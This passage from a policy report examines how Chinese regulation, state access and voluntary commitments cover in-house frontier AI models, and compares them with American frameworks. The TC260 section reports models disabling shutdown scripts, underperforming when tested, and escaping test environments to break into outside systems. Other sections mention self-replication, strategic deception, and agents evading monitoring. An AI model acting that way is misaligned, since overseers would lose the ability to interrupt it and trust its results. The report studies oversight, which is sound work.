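The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with loss of control much more directly. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance, and none is binding.

The 2024 version contained China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That version said no one could rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later tied that principle to threats to human survival.

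Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading a system's risks by where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). This could matter for in-house models, since a system with few users could still receive a high risk grade for its intelligence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a roadmap for future standards and finds in it a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

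TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, moves from future scenarios to behaviour that developers and testers have already reported. One model altered or disabled a shutdown script so that it could continue its task. Another deliberately performed badly once it detected that it was being tested. Models have also escaped a test environment and broken into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework names no company, but the last example matches the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The framework concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt a system and to trust its test results. Its preface adds that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that AI's speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control.

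These dangers lead Western lawmakers to ask about in-house models. The Framework even raises a version of the information problem when it says that the makers of closed models design their safety mechanisms alone and that outsiders can hardly audit them. But it directs this criticism at closed models, which most leading American developers sell, and describes different weaknesses in open ones. It also calls AI innovation and development the "first priority".

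Its checks are not ready either. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from 央广网 (China National Radio), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that version 3.0 of the framework combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. A regulator that lacks those tests for public products is unlikely to have better ones for models it has not seen.

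### Agents, emergencies and the safety benchmark

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning body, issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines ask developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. They also say users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. These measures would help an engineer supervising an in-house coding agent, but the guidelines treat agents mainly as "key forms of AI products and services", in the words of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). As ministerial opinions, they do not carry penalties like those for breaking a law. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026)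 describes them as preparation for China's first dedicated policy framework on agents.

Beijing had already shown that it could restrict agents inside organisations without a new law. Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted the open-source agent OpenClaw in early 2026. Central regulators then limited its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or core production data. The episode is evidence that Chinese regulators care about more than what the public sees. But the limits applied to state bodies using someone else's tool, and the government has far more authority over state bodies than over a private developer's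 research.

The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute among these instruments that now mentions AI directly. Its October 2025 amendment added Article 20, which requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics governance, risk monitoring and security supervision. The Legal 500 notes that the article sets no detailed duties. Developers cannot violate it because its requirements are for the government, but regulators can cite it when they write more specific rules.

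China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, TC260 followed with a guide for providers of generative AI services, which sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guide covers cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A developer could apply this advice to its own staff's use of a model, but the guide is not binding and addresses companies that run services.

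MIIT's safety benchmark is so far the least relevant of these instruments to in-house models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build a common test for generative AI. The test will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, using automated stress tests and human oversight. It covers 31 risks in five categories, probably taken from the filing standard, which also lists 31. Testers could run it on an unreleased model, but a good score would be little evidence of whether the model could hack its developer's servers.

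In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, published tests of 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. This shows that Chinese institutions can test for at least one capability that the filing standard omits. No rule yet requires developers to submit in-house models to such tests.

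### Prospects for a general AI law

A general AI law could turn some of this guidance into duties, but no official draft exists. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. In its 2026 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Research is an early stage, and he did not commit China to a date.

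Scholars have proposed AI laws of their own, but these drafts have no legal effect. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). According to The Legal 500, the academy's proposal includes a dedicated AI regulator, special obligations for foundation models and licences for high-risk AI activities. Unlike a licence for services, a licence for activities could in principle cover training or in-house use. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law have proposed a second draft, with stronger governance of advanced AI and a fuller system of liability.

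A government draft could just as easily copy the Interim Measures and exempt research. Developers would have reason to press for that. DeepSeek and Alibaba employees helped write an article in *Science* that, according to Zhang and colleagues, praised the openness of China's current approach to innovation and asked for a consolidated law to make the rules clearer.

### Adding safety frameworks to emergency response

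Zhang and colleagues propose a way to regulate frontier AI that does not depend on a new AI law. Their paper, first circulated in November 2025, has authors from Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji universities and from Western institutions. They recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and oblige frontier developers to maintain a frontier safety framework, which they call a frontier safety policy. The Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases, and they propose tasks for AI developers and officials in each.

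1. **Prevention and preparedness.** The developer writes its framework before a model becomes dangerous, with safeguards for each level of capability. Companies and officials set up channels for sharing warnings.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** The developer tests its models regularly against the framework's thresholds and watches for suspicious use. Companies that rent out computing power look for signs of an AI copying itself.
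3. **Response and rescue.** The developer fixes the problem, reports it, and suspends or restricts access to a critically dangerous model, including access by its own staff.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators find out what failed without assigning blame, and the developer updates its framework and rehearses for the next emergency.

Suppose a developer's threshold is the ability to carry out a full cyberattack without help. Under this system, the developer would have chosen its safeguards in advance, perhaps tighter security for the model's weights and fewer permissions for in-house agents. A test that showed the capability would trigger them before any attack took place. Zhang and colleagues compare this to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes that limit harm once one starts.

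The main argument for the proposal is that the institutions already exist. Officials know the four phases from handling floods and epidemics, TC260 has applied them to AI, and the filing standard shows regulators are willing to set numerical tests. Because the first two phases apply throughout research and development, they would also cover a model the public never uses.

But disaster planning may suit in-house AI less well than the paper suggests. Officials can see a flood or count infections, but they can't see a model behaving strangely on a company's servers. Early warning would have to come from the developer's own tests, which the developer has a commercial reason to make lenient. If companies also chose their own thresholds, a mandatory Chinese framework would have the same weakness as California's. For the system to count as oversight, regulators would need to set minimum thresholds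 or check the tests themselves. The paper is a recommendation to the government, which has not adopted it.

### Preparation for real duties, or principles without a mechanism

Some evidence suggests that Beijing is preparing to impose duties on frontier developers. Labelling moved from a practice guide to mandatory rules in two years. The Safety Governance Framework has become more specific with each version, and Article 20 gives regulators a statutory basis for further rules. Xi Jinping also told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

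The other reading is that these texts state principles without giving anyone the means to apply them. Regulators' choices support this reading. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide enforcement campaign against unlawful AI applications, targeting missing filings, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, missing labels and false or harmful content. MIIT chose similar subjects for the benchmark it began three months later. Both decisions came after TC260 had twice warned about loss of control. Labelling is also a favourable example for the optimists, because it helps the government control information, which has long been its priority in regulating AI. TC260's 2024 warnings to providers about deception and self-replication did not serve that priority, and they dropped out of the filing standard.

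The sceptical reading better fits the position in December 2026. Ethics review is the only one of these instruments that obliges a company to do anything about an in-house model, and it does not require the tests that would reveal a dangerous one. The optimistic reading could still prove right over the next few years, and the government could act without a general AI law. MIIT and the science ministry can change the list of projects that need expert review at any time. If they added systems that automate AI research, each such project would need an outside opinion before it went ahead and a follow-up review about every six months.

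## State and Party access to Chinese AI companies

Besides regulating AI, Chinese officials can sit on a company's board, summon its executives, delay their trips abroad or decide who invests in it. They have used most of these powers on companies that build AI. In the known cases, they wanted to control content, protect data, keep know-how in China or build up domestic industry.

| Channel | Legal basis | What officials can learn | What they can stop |
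|---|---|---|---|
| Party committee or branch inside the company | Company Law, Article 18 | What members see and hear at work | Nothing formally, in a private company |
| Special management share, a small state stake with a board seat or veto | 2017 rules on internet news services; the company's own articles | Board papers of the unit concerned | Decisions that need the state director's consent |
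| Duty to assist intelligence work | National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Any record an intelligence agency says it needs | Nothing directly |
| Summons for talks | Data Security Law, Article 44, and similar clauses elsewhere | Executives' answers and whatever inspectors see on site | Public services; in practice often more |
| State funding and computing power | Investment contracts and industrial policy | Accounts, budgets and how many chips a customer rents | Future money, chips and electricity |
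| Travel limits | State Council exit rules; unpublished instructions | Who plans to go where | Trips and moves to foreign employers |
| Talks on overseas access | Export control and technology trade law | Plans for unreleased models | Foreign sales and the publication of weights |

### Party committees and state board seats

Article 18 of the Company Law, in the version in force since July 2024, provides for a Communist Party organisation in each company and requires the company to support its activities. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more full members work. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major business questions. Most of China's leading AI start-ups are private companies, where the Party organisation promotes Party policy, works with the trade union and checks that the company obeys the law, but has no formal vote on business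 decisions.

In April 2018 China's broadcasting regulator closed a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, which now builds frontier models, over vulgar content. In response, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

A Party secretary could hear of an alarming experiment from an engineer who is a Party member and pass the news on. But few of the people who run the labs appear to be members. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese company filings by the business-data firm WireScreen, counts seven Party members among 52 leaders of Chinese AI profiled in February 2025. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

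Special management shares give the state a more formal role. In April 2021 an entity backed by a fund that the CAC had set up bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. In January 2023 a similar entity bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a subsidiary in Alibaba's digital media business. The Financial Times reported that month that ByteDance's state director had a say over business strategy, investment plans and senior appointments, as well as content. A director with those rights could ask what an in-house model can do and object to the budget for its successor. By contrast, a seat at Guangzhou Lujiao gives no formal view of work on Alibaba's Qwen models, which the company's cloud business developed.

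According to WireScreen, a national AI fund held 0.28% of DeepSeek in August 2026, and on the reported terms it was the only outside investor with votes. The stake resembles a golden share, but the report mentions no board seat or veto, and the fund could not outvote the founder, Liang Wenfeng, who held 81.6%. A shareholder in a Chinese limited company can ask to inspect its account books, which would show how much DeepSeek spends on training but not what its models do.

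### The intelligence law

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. The law also lets officers with the right approval enter restricted premises and read files, and anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention.

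This channel gives the state a wider view than any other. An agency could in principle ask for a model's weights, its test results or recent logs from the company's in-house AI agents. The law tells agencies to act lawfully and respect rights, but it gives companies no procedure for contesting a request before an independent judge. The law does not let officers order a company to stop an experiment, though they could alert a department that can.

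The law's stated purposes include preventing risks to national security, which could cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control. No agency is publicly known to have used the law on an AI developer for any reason, and the duty of secrecy makes such a case unlikely to become public.

### Summonses and the DeepSeek investigation

Chinese regulators can summon a company's managers for talks, known as *yuetan*, to question them and tell them what to fix. Article 44 of the Data Security Law allows this when officials find a significant risk in how an organisation handles data, and laws on cybersecurity and other subjects contain similar clauses. A summons is formally milder than a fine, but companies rarely treat it as optional. On 2 November 2020 financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange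 suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history.

The most revealing AI case began on 10 September 2026, when Anthropic published a 154-page report alleging that seven Chinese developers had sent customers' questions to its Claude models and collected the answers (The Information, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*). Training a model on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, is part of a developer's in-house work. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the CAC summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reports, adds that officials went to both companies' offices to question executives and staff. The officials feared that sensitive military, police and corporate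 data had reached an American company.

The CAC can get inside a lab within days, and Stan points out that it does not need a court to act. Its choice of targets indicates that it was investigating data leaks, since it started with the two companies whose cases, as Anthropic described them, raised the most concern about leaked data. An investigation into how Chinese models were trained would have started with Alibaba, which accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the seven companies, or about four fifths. Moonshot accounted for about 23 million and DeepSeek for just over 12 million.

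The timing also gives no sign that the CAC was routinely examining in-house development. Anthropic logged the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns between May and July, and the CAC acted only after the report appeared in September. Either the regulator did not know what some of the country's best-known labs were sending abroad, or it knew and did nothing until the matter became public. American agencies had suggested on 8 September that the Chinese government might have been aware of the campaigns. By 22 September the CAC had not decided on any penalty, and no outcome appears to have become public since.

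### State money and computing power

State capital has become harder for Chinese AI companies to avoid. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital deals in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Public funds have replaced some of that money. Cheng (2026) reported in the state-run China Daily in May that funds backed by Beijing and Shanghai had invested in Moonshot, as had the state-owned operator China Mobile, and described these investors as part of a "national team". DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October from investors that included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported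 on 20 November that company records listed China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors.

Ownership is a poor guide to control. No government body owns shares in Moonshot directly, but WireScreen traced 18.1% of the company to 18 government bodies that invest through funds. The largest holding, 7.4%, belongs to the national pension fund, and a district office holds 0.1%. A pension fund that invests through someone else's partnership usually receives financial reports but has no say in the company's research. DeepSeek's commercial investors reportedly accepted non-voting shares in an earlier round in June. The state's hold over these companies comes instead from their next funding round, because a developer that expects to need another $16 billion has a reason to keep state investors happy.

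*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) also describes how the state plans data centres and power supply together, and how informal guidance steers state-linked cloud companies away from Nvidia's chips towards Chinese ones. A state-owned cloud company can see that a customer has rented thousands of chips for two months, which suggests a large training run, but it does not normally see what the model can do.

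The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Technical failures forced the company back to Nvidia's chips for training and helped to delay the model's launch. In the arithmetic of the race objection, that delay counts toward *c*, the time Chinese developers lose.

### Limits on staff travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing had begun requiring some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. By late September the requirement had spread to more founders and executives, and to some of their spouses and children, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the requirement is not a complete ban and that its exact scope is unclear. The same controls had previously applied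 mostly to managers of state companies and researchers in sensitive fields.

New State Council rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who break export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026; The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Officials conveyed the approval requirements for AI staff privately, so it is unclear how far those requirements rest on the published rules.

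The limits protect secrets and keep talent from foreign employers. If anything, they reduce safety as a side effect, because they would make it harder for an engineer to leave China to warn people abroad about an in-house model, and for researchers who study the same dangers in different countries to meet.

### The July talks on overseas access

Officials came closest to unreleased frontier models in the early summer of 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce led about a month of meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The National Development and Reform Commission also attended. The discussions covered models the companies had not yet released, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times that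 relied on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

Participants discussed limits on both closed models and those whose weights anyone can download. Officials also raised making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who can fund AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the scope of the limits had not been decided and that they might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether any would take effect.

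At a roundtable in May, legal experts proposed something close to a capability threshold. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models. To run such a system, officials would have to learn what a model can do before its release, which would give them information about in-house models that American regulators mostly lack.

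But such a system would leave in-house use unregulated, as the filing rules do. If officials barred a model from release because it was too good at finding software flaws, its developer's engineers could presumably continue to use it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. A ban on foreign sales would therefore reduce their revenue, which could slow their research.

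### No known check for dangerous capabilities

No published account describes any of these channels being used to examine an in-house model for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The July talks were about who would get the models. The September investigation covered two labs' development work, but officials were looking for leaked data.

The closest examples come from outside these channels. Regulators restricted state bodies' use of the OpenClaw agent in early 2026, and a government-affiliated institute tested whether 15 code-generating models would help attackers. Both cases involved products that were already available. Officials may have asked about in-house dangers at a meeting that nobody has described, but a single question would not amount to oversight, which requires someone with a standing duty to look.

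### The case that access is stronger than any Western bill

One argument that Chinese developers are more constrained than American ones is that Beijing can act quickly. Chinese authorities stopped Ant's share sale in a day. In April 2026 the state planner ordered Meta, an American company, to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. A Chinese lab told to shut down an experiment would probably comply the same day. In the United States, a halt under the FRONTIER Act would expire, and the company could demand a hearing. Washington has shown some of the same power as Beijing, as when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but American companies can sue.

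Fear of such action may also make companies that never receive an order more careful to avoid embarrassing accidents. From 2020 to 2022, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after its American listing and wiped out much of the private tutoring industry, according to a history of Chinese AI policy that the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025.

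The argument's weakness is that an official must hear of a danger and recognise it before deciding to act. Suppose agents inside a lab start evading their developer's monitoring, and the chances of those three steps are 10%, 50% and 90%. The state then steps in 4.5% of the time. For a regulator that receives compulsory reports, employs specialists and has to defend its order at a hearing, the chances might be 60%, 70% and 50%, so it would step in 21% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the power to act without a hearing adds little when the first two chances are low. The Claude case suggests that Chinese officials may be unlikely to hear of dangers even at the country's most prominent labs, since the regulator moved only after a foreign company had published the evidence.

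Fear of punishment can also reduce safety. A lab manager who expects a harsh and unpredictable response to bad news has a reason to keep it from officials. China's ethics rules for AI also do not give whistleblowers the specific protection that California and Illinois do.

### The case that access pushes companies to go faster

The opposite argument is that the state's access serves goals unrelated to safety and may even increase the danger. The claim about goals fits the record well. Content was the main concern when ByteDance expanded its Party work, and it also explains the golden shares. Secrecy is the reason for the travel limits and the investigation of DeepSeek. State investment supports industrial policy. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* argues that Beijing's stake in DeepSeek is meant to tie the company's product development more closely to the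 rest of China's AI supply chain.

The claim about speed has some support. According to The Straits Times, Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos model against them. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. A government that sees a rival's hacking model as a threat has reason to want an equivalent quickly, and public money helps a lab build one. If state support saves a developer more time than state interference wastes, *c* is negative, and the gap with overseen American companies grows.

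In several documented cases, state involvement has hindered AI companies. Pressure to use Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's model. Travel limits make it harder to recruit from abroad and exchange ideas, and the CAC's questions took up executives' time at two leading labs. The Carnegie Endowment finds that China's leaders loosen control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. In 2023, after ChatGPT made the leaders feel behind, Baidu and others lobbied successfully for softer rules on generative AI. In 2025 the leaders felt confident about AI but worried about the economy. Carnegie considers this combination new and its effects hard to predict.

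The Chinese state seems to both help and hinder its AI developers, in a balance that varies by company and over time. This weakens any version of the race objection that assumes Chinese labs work without interference. It doesn't support the claim that state access substitutes for oversight, because this kind of interference slows a lab without checking its models.

### What outsiders cannot see

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources and corporate records. Party committees in private companies don't publish their minutes, and the intelligence law forbids people to discuss the requests they receive, so an official could ask a lab for its dangerous-capability tests without outsiders knowing. Share registers can also mislead, because votes, board seats and nominee arrangements can each separate ownership from control, according to WireScreen.

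The lack of reported inspections is still some evidence that Beijing does not regularly inspect labs for loss of control, since one such visit would probably have leaked by now. The July talks reached the press within weeks, the summonses within twelve days of Anthropic's report, and the travel limits even though officials announced them privately. But those stories affected foreign investors, customers or families, who had reasons to talk. A technical inspection might involve ten engineers and no money, so it could be less likely to leak.

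California keeps developers' summaries of in-house risk confidential too, but the law requiring them is public, so a journalist or legislator can ask whether the state received one. No published Chinese rule requires developers to send the government an assessment of whether their in-house models could escape control, so people there have no known filing to ask about.

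## Chinese developers' safety commitments and what they disclose

Chinese developers have also made voluntary safety commitments. These matter to the race objection because any pause they caused would add to *c*, the time Chinese developers lose. But most don't specify when work must stop, and the companies publish little that would show whether they keep their commitments.

### The December 2024 commitments

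In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.AI), as well as ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot and StepFun, two start-ups that also build large models, are not on the list. The signatories promised to:

1. name a leader and a team for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risk across the "entire AI development and deployment life cycle";
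2. have red teams, meaning specialists who try to make a model misbehave, test each model before its release or update;
3. protect training data from tampering and restrict access to users' data;
4. secure the hardware and software that AI systems run on, and regularly try to break into them;
5. tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
6. study the safety of new applications such as AI agents, including their "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

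None of these clauses mentions a model that only the developer's staff use. The promise to manage risk across the life cycle comes closest to covering one, since development includes the months before release. The promise of red-team testing is tied to a release or an update, so it might never apply to a model that stays in-house. Zhang and colleagues quote the pledge as also promising continuous testing throughout a model's life, which would cover in-house use more clearly, but that sentence isn't in the alliance's English text.

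If Alibaba's engineers found that an in-house agent could copy itself to an outside server, the company's promise to manage that risk would still let it keep using the agent, and it would not have to tell anyone. The transparency clause relies on model documentation and service agreements, which a company doesn't need to write for a tool it doesn't offer to customers.

The largest gap in the Chinese commitments is that they omit red lines, the levels of danger at which a company promises to stop. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares them with the commitments that other companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, which centre on red lines. The two texts share much of their language, and the Chinese one has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted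 to show it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines looked too restrictive. The "baselines" in the Chinese text could serve a similar purpose, but each company sets its own, and the text does not commit a company to any particular step when a model crosses one.

The commitments have the government's implicit backing. The industry ministry, MIIT, guides the alliance, and a ministry think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the pledge. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 pledge could also foreshadow regulation, but the earlier rules govern what the public sees, so they are a weak precedent for a rule on in-house models.

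At the World AI Conference in July 2025, a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presented an updated version of the commitments. The update asks signatories to do more to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". According to Zhang and colleagues, five companies that had not signed the original signed the update. DeepSeek was not among the signatories, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats as notable. Its absence may mean little, because the update may have been closer to a work plan for the industry than a new pledge.

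### Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed in Seoul made a much stronger promise, which was that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Because the promise covers development, a company that found an intolerable risk would have to stop building the model even if it planned to use it only in-house. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also calls for companies to protect unreleased model weights from insiders and hackers.

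Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that the organisers quietly updated the list then. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek were still not on it.

Signatories had also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which the organisers expected before the Paris summit. Each framework was to explain when a severe risk would count as intolerable and in what circumstances the company might not deploy a model, MLex (2025) reported. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025, none of them Chinese. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had therefore promised to stop at a threshold they had not disclosed.

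### The Shanghai framework and Z.AI's companion to it

The most detailed Chinese document on red lines comes from outside the large commercial developers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is separate from TC260's government-backed Safety Governance Framework, which has a similar name.

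Under this framework, a developer estimates a model's abilities before training it, tests it before release and monitors it afterwards. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds safeguards and outside scrutiny before going further. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on both further development and release. One red line for biological weapons is a model that makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. Developers test for this with published sets of biology questions.

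A company that followed these rules might have to halt an in-house model, but the rules are voluntary, since the framework is meant as an example for developers to adopt.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested a range of models against the lines. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), found that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research and development, the danger most closely linked to in-house use. Several reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had crossed yellow lines for self-replication or for strategic deception and scheming. An update in February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios.

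The first results are now out of date. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on the company's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

The framework has since reached version 2.0, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion document for models whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026 Z.AI became the first large Chinese developer to put its name to it. Many precautions in version 2.0 assume that the developer can restrict access to the model, monitor its use or withdraw it. Developers can do none of these after an open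 release, so the companion sets more conservative warning levels for testing before release.

That reasoning also makes the in-house period more important for Chinese developers, most of whom publish their models' weights. Until release, the developer controls every copy and can still switch the model off. Tse and colleagues do not make this argument. They leave loss of control off their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than a closed release does. That limit is sensible for a document about release, but it means the companion adds little on the danger of in-house models that most concerns regulators. Z.AI helped write the companion, but it is guidance for open-weight developers in general, so it does not fulfill the company's promise in Seoul to publish a framework with its own thresholds.

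### What American developers promise about in-house use

The three leading American developers have made more specific promises. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, extended safety cases to large-scale in-house use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the developer has reduced a risk to a manageable level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered significant agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI promised safeguards during development as well as at release for the highest level of danger, which it calls "critical".

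Anthropic's May 2025 policy set a threshold at which a model could do the job of a junior researcher at the company. Past that point, Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, a risk that can arise even if the model is used only inside the company.

| Commitment or framework | Who made it | What it covers before release | When work stops |
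|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Risk management during development; tests before release or update | No point set |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese; two more Chinese companies by February 2025 | Risk assessment across the life cycle; security of unreleased weights | When risks pass a threshold that each company sets |
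| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, for others to adopt | Forecasts before training; tests before release | A red line can limit development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI | Major new agents used only in-house | If a model reaches "critical" capability without adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Safety case for large-scale in-house use, past a research threshold | No general halt for in-house work |
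| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic | Written case on misaligned goals, past a research threshold | If safeguards fall behind; dropped in February 2026 |

California's SB 53 now requires the American companies to cover in-house use in their frameworks, but they can still withdraw their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to unilaterally pause training if safeguards fell behind with a promise of regular public reports on risk. It reasoned that a pause by one company would achieve little while its competitors carried on. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

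Both changes write the race objection into the companies' own promises. But only a release can trigger OpenAI's clause, so a Chinese lab's in-house use of a dangerous model would not, and OpenAI probably would not find out about such a model anyway. In the arithmetic of the race objection, these exceptions keep *d* small, because a developer that can drop a safeguard when a competitor gets ahead will seldom lose much time to it.

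The frameworks are also hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, but they differ on thresholds and how often companies test. Some would have a company delete a dangerous model's weights, while others would only have it pause development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, graded the twelve frameworks published by then on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies committed to pausing development at a specified capability, which is the promise that matters most for in-house models. One framework scored zero on two criteria because it did not justify leaving out risks such as manipulation and loss of control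 and did not include an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers.

American companies' promises about in-house use of AI are therefore more specific than Chinese companies' promises, but neither would meet a strict standard. Six American companies are to hire auditors under the September 2026 accord with the White House, which may make some of the American promises easier to check.

### Counting the published tests

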